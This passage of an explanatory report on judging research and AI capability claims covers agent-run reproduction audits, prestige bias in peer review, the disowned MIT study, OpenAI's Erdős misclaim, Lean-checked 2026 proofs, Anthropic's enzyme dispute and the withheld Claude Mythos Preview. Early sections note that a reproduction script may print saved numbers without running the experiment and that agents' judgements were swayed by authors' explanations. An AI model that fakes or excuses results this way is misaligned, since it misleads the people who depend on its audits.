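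In a much larger effort covering the same conference, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days, Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced. It found at least one false or contested claim in 23%. The organizers, Hugging Face and the website AlphaXiv, let participants choose papers that interested them, so the sample isn't random. Separate teams also reached conflicting results on 242 papers, which shows that results can depend on who runs the test. The organizers withdrew one finding that a paper was wrong because the agent had compared running times in different units.

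*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) is the best guide to reading failure rates in reproduction studies, and it shows that a failed reproduction doesn't always mean the paper is at fault. The researchers had an agent check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers before a conference published them, and asked each paper's authors to explain in advance what their code could reproduce. The agent failed to reproduce 85 of the results, but judged that in 68 of those cases (80%) the authors had nothing to fix or explain. For instance, privacy rules may prevent authors from sharing data, or an experiment may take too long to repeat.

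Three of the 48 successful checks still revealed something that the authors needed to correct or clarify. Success can also be misleading because a script may print a paper's table from saved numbers without running the experiment. Dong and colleagues found that the authors' explanations influenced the agent's judgements, so the agent may have excused some faults that a more suspicious reviewer would have pursued. Human reviewers approved the requests sent to authors. The authors' responses and further checks closed all 20 requests, although some results remained unverified.

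Agents also fail when nothing is wrong with the paper. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. The researchers chose one result from each paper in advance, along with a margin of error and a computing budget. An agent succeeded if it obtained that result by running the experiment itself.

| What the authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
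|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

For the first group, Salunkhe and colleagues had confirmed that the necessary files were available, yet every agent failed on most of the papers. The agents often gave up early, and their failed attempts used an average of 29% of the computing budget. Their most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. None of the four agents used a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Their success rates are therefore better treated as a minimum for how many of these papers someone could reproduce than as an estimate of how many are correct. The drop from 41% to 15% fits Gundersen's finding that shared code helps, although the three groups of papers may differ in other ways.

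### University and company authors

The available comparisons of university and company papers measure how much each kind of author shares, not how often their papers replicate. Replication rates would give readers a more direct reason to trust one kind of author over the other.

Coakley and colleagues compared university papers with papers that had at least one company author on seven kinds of documentation, including code, data and hardware, at each conference in each year. University papers did better in 177 comparisons and company papers in 200, a difference small enough to be chance. University papers were ahead until 2017, and company papers have been ahead since 2018.

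Smaller studies that looked only at code found that companies share less:

- In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that the odds of releasing code for a paper written entirely by company authors were 22% of those for one written entirely by university authors. If 80% of the university papers released code, for example, about 47% of the company papers would. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 90% of the odds.
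- *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) found public code or data for 94% of university papers and 75% of company papers at a conference on language processing.
- In research on AI for health, *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) found that company authors shared code slightly less often than others, though most papers in every group shared none.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as a company paper if even one author worked in industry, so the group includes many collaborations with universities. If companies mainly withhold code from papers they write alone, combining the two kinds of paper would hide much of the difference. They also gave a description of the hardware as much weight as the code itself.

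Companies choose what to publish, too. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies still submitting papers may do so when the code no longer gives them a competitive advantage. Good documentation in those papers is therefore weak evidence about the work companies keep private. None of the four studies re-ran the papers, so the studies can't show whether university or company results are more often correct.

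### Why replication rates and reporting gaps can't be compared

Epoch AI's re-runs of commercial models differed from the developers' scores by about a point on average, while SAI reproduced more than 80% of a paper's claims for fewer than one in ten papers. This doesn't show that companies are more reliable than universities, because the re-runs tested only whether the same finished model gets the same score again, which doesn't require retraining it. Replicating a paper tests whether the method works as described, and an outsider often has to build the system and its baselines to do it. Missing files or insufficient computing power can prevent a replication, but they rarely matter to someone who pays to send questions to a model.

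The studies also treat missing results differently. Gundersen and colleagues counted the five papers for which they got no result as failures, which gave an overall success rate of 50%. Leaving those five out would raise it to 65%. Donahue's comparison for SPAR left out models that had no outside score. If it had counted them as failures, developers would have looked much less reliable without any change in their scores.

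The same gap between two scores can count as a successful reproduction in one kind of study and a discrepancy in the other. Suppose a paper reports 80% and an outsider who rebuilds the system gets 73%. In some cases, Raff accepted any result within 10% of the published figure, here 72% or higher, so the paper could count as reproduced. For a commercial model on GPQA Diamond, a 7-point gap would have been larger than any Epoch AI found, and large enough to count as a discrepancy.

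Outsiders can't run the equivalent of an academic replication on most leading commercial models. Gundersen and colleagues warn that results from models whose code and training data are secret may be almost impossible to reproduce independently. Even if a company's reporting gap is small, outsiders can't test its explanation of why the model is good, such as a new training method. A university group that releases its code and data lets others test its explanation, and some of the failed replications of its work exist because it made testing possible.

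## A disowned MIT study and what prestige predicts

When authors release neither code nor data, readers may have to judge a paper mostly by the name of the authors' university. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) reported that an AI tool had greatly increased the output of scientists at a large American company. Toner-Rodgers was a second-year doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and two of the university's best-known economists championed the paper. Six months after it appeared, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

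### The paper and MIT's statement

According to the paper, the company's laboratory gave 1,018 scientists a tool that suggested recipes for new compounds, and the scientists chose which ones to make and test. The laboratory introduced the tool in three waves from May 2022 and assigned teams to the waves at random, so Toner-Rodgers could compare scientists who had the tool with similar ones still waiting for it.

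The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the number of product prototypes using new compounds rose by 17%. It also reported that the top tenth of scientists increased their output by 81%, while the bottom third gained little.

The study interested economists because it was presented as the first causal evidence from real industrial research, whereas earlier studies had mostly measured how AI affects routine writing and programming. The Wall Street Journal's *MIT Says It No Longer Stands Behind Student’s AI Research Paper* names Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and David Autor as its two champions. Acemoglu's support was especially persuasive because the results were hard to reconcile with his own forecast that large effects of AI on science were more than a decade away. The Wall Street Journal,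 Nature and The Atlantic all covered the paper, according to Futurism. The European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

Acemoglu and Autor came to doubt the research and took their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. On May 16 MIT published *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), stating that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the truth of the research. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT had told Toner-Rodgers, who was no longer at the university, to withdraw the paper from the public archive arXiv. When that didn't happen, MIT asked arXiv to mark it as withdrawn.

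MIT didn't disclose the outcome of its review, citing student privacy law and its own policy, and it didn't publicly explain what was wrong with the data. arXiv removed the paper over the validity of the data and "incomplete Institutional Review Board requirements," according to an editor's note in The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025). Such boards approve research on people, and the paper included a claim that MIT's board had approved its survey of the scientists.

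The paper itself contained other reasons for caution. It had one author and didn't name the company, so outsiders couldn't ask the laboratory whether the experiment had taken place. The results also fitted together unusually well. The paper argued that AI made scientists' judgement more valuable, and reported that when the laboratory fired 3% of its researchers, 83% of them were in the bottom quarter for judgement. Real data can be this tidy, but tidy results from an unnamed company are a good reason to ask to see the data.

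An economist could judge the paper's design and statistics by reading it, but could not tell where the data came from. So praise from Acemoglu and Autor was good evidence that the question was important and the method suitable, but much weaker evidence that the numbers were right.

Readers also have to take MIT's disavowal on trust, since the evidence behind it is confidential. But the statement embarrassed the university and two of its leading professors, who would have had little reason to make it if the data had been sound.

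### Experiments that change the name on a paper

Researchers have tested how much an author's name affects expert judges by changing which names the judges see. In the cleanest experiment, *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), the team used a finance paper by two of its members, Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institution with 42. A journal's editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 did.

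Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some neither. The main comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name could not have affected who agreed to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection (%) | Recommended acceptance or minor changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65 | 10 |
| None | 48 | 24 |
| Smith | 23 | 59 |

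Compared with showing no name, showing Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding a recommendation to reject by about 3.2, and showing Inoua's roughly halved them. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although all reviewers saw the same data and conclusions.

In ordinary reviewing, the penalty for being unknown may be smaller. When the invitation named Inoua, the reviewers who accepted were less harsh, and the difference from fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained. The experiment also used only one manuscript, and anonymous reviewers were almost evenly split on it. A name would probably matter less for a paper that was obviously excellent or bad.

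Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, studied 500 papers submitted to WSDM 2017, a selective computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups. The single-blind group saw the authors' names and employers, and the double-blind group did not. Each paper was meant to get two reviewers from each group.

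The researchers used the double-blind reviewers' scores to estimate each paper's quality, then measured whether single-blind reviewers favored certain authors beyond what that quality would predict. The table's last column applies each result to a paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance of a favorable review.

| Feature of the paper | Multiplier on the odds of a favorable review | 95% interval | Chance of a favorable review, up from 30% |
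|---|---|---|---|
| Author at a top company | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 | 47% |
| Famous author | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 | 41% |
| Author at a top university | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 | 40% |

The top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook. Tomkins and Heavlin worked at Google, but bias toward their employer can't easily explain a finding that reviewers rated Google's papers too highly.

The multipliers may be too high for another reason. The scores of two double-blind reviewers for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so even their average was a rough measure of quality, with about 45% of its variation coming from disagreement between reviewers by the usual formula. If top companies' papers were better in ways the average missed, single-blind reviewers could have noticed this from the papers themselves, and it would have been counted as an effect of the name. Reviewers also helped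 choose their papers, and single-blind reviewers asked for papers from top institutions more often. Huber's experiment avoids both problems because every reviewer judged the same manuscript.

Other experiments have had less consistent results. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, describe a study by Rebecca Blank of 1,498 papers submitted to a leading economics journal. When reviewers could see the authors' names, authors at mid-ranked institutions did better, but there was no significant difference for those at top institutions. They also describe a test in which two psychologists resubmitted 12 published papers to the same journals under invented names and obscure institutions. The journals recognized three and rejected eight of the other nine. Those rejections may not reflect the loss of prestige, because nobody resubmitted the papers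 under their real names for comparison, and reviewers are inconsistent anyway. When a leading AI conference reviewed some papers twice, the results implied that a second committee would have accepted only 38% to 64% of the papers the first had accepted.

Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022), a summary by researchers who compared peer review with and without authors' names, reports that reviewers disagreed more when the names were hidden. But two reviewers who both trust a famous author may agree even when the paper is wrong, so greater agreement isn't evidence of greater accuracy.

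### Whether prestigious work is more reliable

These experiments don't prove that the reviewers were irrational. If Nobel laureates' papers are usually better, a laureate's name is evidence of quality, and a sensible reviewer might use it to settle doubts the manuscript leaves open. Whether reviewers gave the name too much weight depends on how much more reliable prestigious work is.

Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, estimated how likely each of 14,126 papers from six top psychology journals was to replicate. They used a machine-learning model trained on the text of 388 papers that other researchers had tried to replicate. The estimates were unrelated to the prestige of an author's university. They were higher for papers whose authors had more publications and citations, and lower for papers that received more media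 attention.

If true, this would be a good reason to trust a researcher's record over an employer's name. But the estimates are a poor substitute for actual replications. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found 37 duplicate entries among the 388 training papers. After removing the duplicates and three papers with conflicting outcomes, they built a similar model that was right 70% of the time. Its estimates were also correlated with features of writing style, such as the number of nouns, so experienced authors may write in a style that raises the model's estimates. The lack of a relationship with university prestige is also weak evidence, because errors in the estimates would hide a modest relationship.

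AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* adds that the 388 papers were too few and too different from the rest to support such predictions. A more recent project, *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, built three AI systems for a similar purpose, and none could tell claims that replicated from those that didn't.

*Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* (Brembs, 2018) reviewed studies that compared the quality of research methods in higher- and lower-ranked journals. In the most striking result, models of molecular structures published in Nature, Science, Cell and two other prestigious journals were significantly worse than average, even after adjusting for the difficulty of the work. Researchers can measure the quality of these models against known distances between atoms. Among 81 studies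 linking genes to psychiatric traits, those in higher-ranked journals tended to have smaller samples and to overstate the link more.

Some of the evidence favors prestige. Higher-ranked journals published fewer duplicated images, and two of four studies in medicine found that papers in higher-ranked journals met more of the standards for good evidence. Brembs is a strong critic of the journal system, and most of the studies reviewed measured the quality of methods instead of trying to replicate results. Still, Brembs's more cautious conclusion, that reliability doesn't depend on the journal, fits the evidence better than the suggestion that prestigious journals are worse. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* later examined 1,630 analyses of gene data and found a correlation of just 0.058 between the quality of an analysis and the rank of its journal, which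 means that journal rank accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in quality by that measure.

A prestigious journal could be careful and still publish many exaggerated results, because it looks for surprising ones. Choosing the most striking of many studies favors results inflated by chance, just as choosing the highest-scoring of 27 identical chatbots does.

Replication attempts confirm that publication in a good journal doesn't guarantee that a result will replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a 49% success rate in replicating 164 papers from 54 well-known journals. The study doesn't compare these journals with obscure ones, though, so it can't show whether papers in obscure journals would have done worse.

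### How far these findings apply to AI claims

The experiments on reviewers probably apply well to people reading company announcements. The reviewers for WSDM, a computer science conference, were experts who had the full paper. Someone reading an announcement usually has less expertise and less evidence, so the company's name may well influence them more. However, none of these experiments tested ordinary readers.

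The failure rates in psychology and genetics are a poor guide to AI capability claims. Many of those failures come from small samples and from journals' preference for positive results. In AI, an outsider with access to a model can often repeat its benchmark test within days. The findings about journal rank are more relevant to academic AI research, where Raff also found no significant relationship between a paper's venue and whether its results could be reproduced.

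Studies of published papers may also understate how informative a name is elsewhere. Suppose elite universities submit better papers on average, but reviewers treat them more leniently. A paper from an unknown university then has to meet a higher standard to get published, so the published papers from both places could be equally reliable even though the submissions were not. No reviewer filters AI companies' announcements this way, so a known company's name could be better evidence about its announcements than a university's name is about its published papers.

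Companies also take more direct responsibility for their claims than universities do for their students' papers. When OpenAI publishes a benchmark score, its own staff have usually run the test, and the company suffers if the score is wrong. A university doesn't normally repeat its students' research before they post it. MIT's name was evidence that Toner-Rodgers had passed a demanding admissions process, but it didn't mean MIT had checked the data.

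### Which signs a novice can use

Even so, ignoring names altogether doesn't work. A reader who can't judge the evidence and refuses to defer to anyone must judge a claim by how plausible it sounds or how well it is written, and Toner-Rodgers's paper did well on both. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts make, whether other experts agree, what qualifications or appraisals they have, what interests might bias them, and how their past claims turned out.

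A novice who can't follow the technical details can still learn from an argument by noticing that one side answers objections while the other avoids them. Goldman recognizes that this sign is imperfect, since a quick and confident debater may be wrong. After a new announcement, novices also have to wait for someone to raise objections.

Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if that person would have agreed with the first whether the claim was true or false. For example, ten followers who repeat everything their teacher says provide no more evidence than the teacher alone. The newspapers and public bodies that cited the MIT paper had no separate data on the laboratory, so their citations added no evidence for the 44% figure. An outside evaluator that runs a new model on its own computers provides much better evidence, because it could have obtained a different score.

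A novice can tell who is competent from qualifications and other experts' appraisals, but competent people can make false claims, and appraisers may not have examined the part that is wrong. Interests are often easier for a novice to assess. A company that sells a model gains from a high score, and a student gains from a famous paper. If anything, Acemoglu had an interest in not praising the study, which was a good reason to believe his praise was sincere.

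Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who can't judge the expert's present claims may not be able to judge the old ones either, but Goldman answers that some claims become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse years in advance, but anyone can see whether it happens on the day. Similarly, a reader who can't run a benchmark can compare the developer's score with those that outsiders publish a few weeks later, and can do this for each new model.

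A second-year student has hardly any record of this kind, and nobody could add to it by checking this result because the company was unnamed. In December 2024 it was reasonable to defer to Acemoglu and Autor enough to take the paper seriously and want the experiment repeated, but not enough to treat the 44% as an established fact in a forecast or policy document.

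## OpenAI's Erdős announcement and the machine-checked proofs of 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems in mathematics, but it had found solutions that other people had already published. About a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic used AI to prove some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and computer science. A computer can check these proofs, so readers didn't need to consider OpenAI's record, and anyone who dismissed the proofs because of the earlier mistake was wrong. A computer can't check in the same way whether a result is new or how much of the work an AI did. Readers still depend partly on Anthropic's word for both in a dispute over an enzyme system that the company announced in September 2026.

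### What GPT-5 found in October 2025

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed a large number of difficult problems, many still unsolved three decades after his death. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, tracks them on a website. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified 10 problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on 11 others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems." The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated his claim.

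Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation," according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). On Bloom's site, "open" means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it," according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom didn't know about. Weil was therefore wrong to call the problems "previously unsolved," though Sellke's phrase "listed as open" was accurate. The mistake was about who had solved the problems, and Bloom didn't suggest that the solutions were wrong.

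Weil deleted the post. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that other OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs and acknowledged that the model had found existing papers. It adds that Terence Tao and other mathematicians still saw the episode as a sign of AI's usefulness. The references were valuable because they could save someone from spending months on a problem solved years ago. Such papers are hard to find when their authors describe the problem in different terms or solve it in passing.

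Some commentators drew a much broader lesson. Olson (2025) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that OpenAI's path to superintelligence looked "ever fuzzier" and that the model had copied answers from the internet and presented them as its own. By Bloom's account, though, GPT-5 had found references, which OpenAI's staff then described as new solutions. Weil's post was good evidence that OpenAI's executives could be careless in claiming that results were new, but very weak evidence about what the company's later models could prove.

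### The proofs of October and November 2026

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called October 6, 2026 "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history." OpenAI had released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is extremely hard to find even an approximate answer slightly better than those a standard method gives. More proofs followed in November.

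| Date in 2026 | Result | Who announced it | Version for the proof checker Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI | Yes |
| About November 20 | Generalized Riemann Hypothesis | Levent Alpöge, using Anthropic's models | 17.4 million lines |
| November 23 | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic | About 73,000 lines |
| November 23 | VP ≠ VNP | OpenAI | About 440,000 lines |
| November 24 | Exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 | OpenAI | Yes |

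The original Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls that someone asked at dinner the night before whether an AI proof was still several years away.

VP ≠ VNP is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the permanent and the determinant. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that both start by picking one number from each row, never using a column twice, and multiplying them. The permanent adds up the products from every possible choice. The determinant adds up the same products but gives some of them a minus sign. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc* and the determinant is *ad* − *bc*.

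Computers can compute determinants quickly even for large tables. For permanents, the best known method takes roughly twice as much work with each extra row and column. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no procedure built from additions and multiplications could compute the permanent in a number of steps polynomial in *n*, the number of rows. Polynomial means at most about *n* raised to some fixed power, such as *n*³ or *n*¹⁰.

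Anthropic and OpenAI both proved Valiant right, and Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) compares their bounds. For large tables, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps is at least

exp(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c* × (log *n*)^(1/3))

where *c* is a positive constant. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so the final power is 1/4 instead of 1/3. In both cases the exponent of *n* keeps growing as the table gets larger, and eventually it exceeds any fixed power. Anthropic's exponent grows faster, so its result is stronger. Both bounds are far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method, so the exact difficulty of the permanent is still unknown.

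The matrix-multiplication result was a greater surprise. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^ω steps, and the method taught in school gives ω = 3. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that lowered the exponent to about 2.81. OpenAI reached 9/4 in October 2026 and proved in November that no method can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that the best possible exponent was 2. He doubted this, though without a strong argument, and expected that proving any lower bound above 2 would be almost as hard as proving P ≠ NP. According to Andreas Maier's article on the result, OpenAI formalized the exponent in Lean, and outside researchers have re-proved the October result.

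A reader who discounted everything OpenAI announced after October 2025 would have been wrong about these results. This is especially clear with VP ≠ VNP, which OpenAI and Anthropic both proved on the same day, though only OpenAI had made the Erdős mistake. Someone who doubted only OpenAI's proof because of that mistake would have been relying on the companies' records for a question the proofs had already settled.

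### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. An author defines the terms, such as a procedure and its number of steps, uses them to state a theorem, and then writes a proof. Lean expands the proof into a long chain of elementary steps. A small program at the core of Lean checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Lean can also list every assumption behind a theorem, so a reader can find out whether the author left a gap or assumed something convenient.

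The same 73,000 lines would pass the check if an anonymous student had posted them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic stated when it released its proof that no human mathematician had checked it. Before proof checkers, that would have been a good reason to wait months before accepting the proof, since long proofs often contain mistakes. With a Lean version, people can run the check themselves, and those who don't know how can rely on the many critics who do. A bug in Lean could in principle let a false proof through, but that risk doesn't depend on the company's honesty.

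A person must still check that the formal theorem matches the one in the announcement. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two proofs, calls this Lean's blind spot. An author might leave out a condition or change a definition without noticing. For example, if the definition of a procedure accidentally allowed addition but not multiplication, no procedure could compute the permanent of a table with two or more rows, since the permanent is a sum of products. The theorem would be easy to prove, and Lean would accept it, but it would not be Valiant's conjecture.

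This is much less work than reading the proof, because only the theorem and the definitions it uses matter, but it requires someone who knows the subject. Anthropic's paper is titled "VP ≠ VNP over every field," where a field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In some fields 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. The theorem for those fields therefore has to use a different formula. Although the title is correct, summarizing the paper as "the permanent is hard in every number system" would be wrong.

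The second proof also helps here, because two companies are less likely to make the same mistake in their formal statements if they wrote them separately. This extra check on the statements is more useful than rechecking the reasoning, which Lean had already verified.

A reader also has to notice that the theorem doesn't settle P versus NP, as Anthropic made clear in the paper's abstract. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. VP ≠ VNP is the version for addition and multiplication only, and ordinary computers have many more ways of finding shortcuts. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks settling P versus NP will take new mathematical methods, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

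Lean can't determine whether a theorem is new, either. The ten old Erdős solutions would have passed if someone had translated them into Lean in October 2025, and Weil's post would still have been false. People can judge novelty more easily when a problem is well known. Specialists had been trying to prove VP ≠ VNP for 47 years and would almost certainly have heard of an earlier proof. For an obscure problem, someone has to search the literature, which is what GPT-5 had done well.

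A correct proof may also be very hard to understand. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years working toward the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that OpenAI's paper was impossible to read without AI help. Her complaint is fair, and the difficulty limits what other mathematicians can learn from the paper, but it doesn't make the theorem doubtful.

Only some of OpenAI's 372 results came with Lean versions. For the rest, readers had to wait for specialists to check them or rely on OpenAI and the mathematicians who advised it, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, who had recommended the release. The company's record is useful for judging these unchecked proofs, since each is more likely to be right if many others produced in the same way have passed in Lean. Once a proof has passed, the record adds almost nothing, because passing is strong enough evidence to outweigh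 nearly any prior opinion of the company.

### Claims about who did the work

Anthropic reported that an internal version of Claude discovered the proof of VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and produced the Lean version, and that the company's researchers helped improve the presentation. Lean can't confirm any of this, because the same files would pass if a mathematician had supplied the main idea.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, raised a related problem with OpenAI. According to *anaguma's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI researchers told him that an internal model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the same problem for a year using Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. They had put their drafts into Codex, so Buckmaster asked whether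 the model had been able to learn from them. His concern is understandable, but the fact that OpenAI worked on the same famous problem isn't evidence that it used the drafts. A Lean check couldn't settle this, because it would show only that the proof was valid.

### The enzyme system

A dispute in biology also centers on novelty and the AI's share of the work. On September 23, 2026, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced a find made "with only high-level direction from our scientists." About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA data. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on the 20 most interesting.

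One of these, which Anthropic named ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a long row of DNA repeats of about 200 letters each. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. In Anthropic's laboratory, the repeats produced distinct pieces of RNA during infection, so they appear to have a function, but nobody knows what it is.

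Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied these enzymes for four years and known about the repeats for more than a year. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding." His team hadn't published the finding, but had shared unpublished work with Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), he told The New York Times he was worried that Anthropic had used that work to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on ART, that it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team couldn't see them.

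The two accounts of novelty are compatible. Mestre could have found the pattern first without publishing it, and Anthropic could have searched the literature honestly and found nothing. As with Bloom's list, a result can be unpublished but still known to someone. Mestre's account also supports part of Anthropic's, since a second group's seeing the same repeats is good evidence that they exist.

The similarity between the findings is weak evidence that Claude learned from Mestre's files. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems." If so, it wouldn't be surprising if another group noticed the repeats independently, but the find would also be less novel than Anthropic suggested. Mestre later told CNN that he wasn't accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and couldn't show that it had. He thought it more plausible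 that the search had involved more human guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

Anthropic's accounts differ on how much of the work Claude did. According to its announcement, the scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely." The technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describes a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which the researchers directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. The researchers had also chosen which family of enzymes to search. The report cites session transcripts in which Claude spotted the unusual repeats by looking directly at the DNA. "Autonomous" therefore seems a fair description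 of how Claude noticed the repeats, but not of the whole study.

Outside scientists disagree about how much credit this deserves. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts," and noted that the report's six authors include four experienced molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought something had really changed, because an agent had taken a broad instruction and judged for itself what mattered in the data.

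Some of the disagreement is about the word "discovery." *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) relays an objection, reported by MIT Technology Review, that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic reasonably cites CRISPR as a counterexample, since scientists first noticed it as a strange repeat. But most strange patterns don't lead to anything comparable, and Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the ART enzyme to be active.

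More evidence could settle parts of the dispute. Dated drafts from Mestre's team would show when it found the repeats. The complete prompts and transcripts would show how much Anthropic's scientists guided the agents, and a list of any earlier searches would show whether this one was unusually successful. Outsiders would find it harder to establish whether Mestre's conversations influenced Claude, because they would need to inspect the training data, which Anthropic controls.

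## Claude Mythos Preview and claims that few outsiders can test

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was so good at breaking into software. Most readers therefore couldn't check the model's ability or Anthropic's reason for withholding it. Later evidence supports the claim that the model was much better than earlier ones at exploiting software flaws, but it's unclear how much better it was at finding them. Anthropic's restrictions have also made its later models' scores harder to interpret. The organizations best placed to test such models depend on the developer for access.

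### What Anthropic claimed and published

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million worth of free use.

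Anthropic's researchers published their evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which described a few flaws that developers had already repaired. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Outsiders could confirm that these flaws were real, but they could not repeat the comparison with Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

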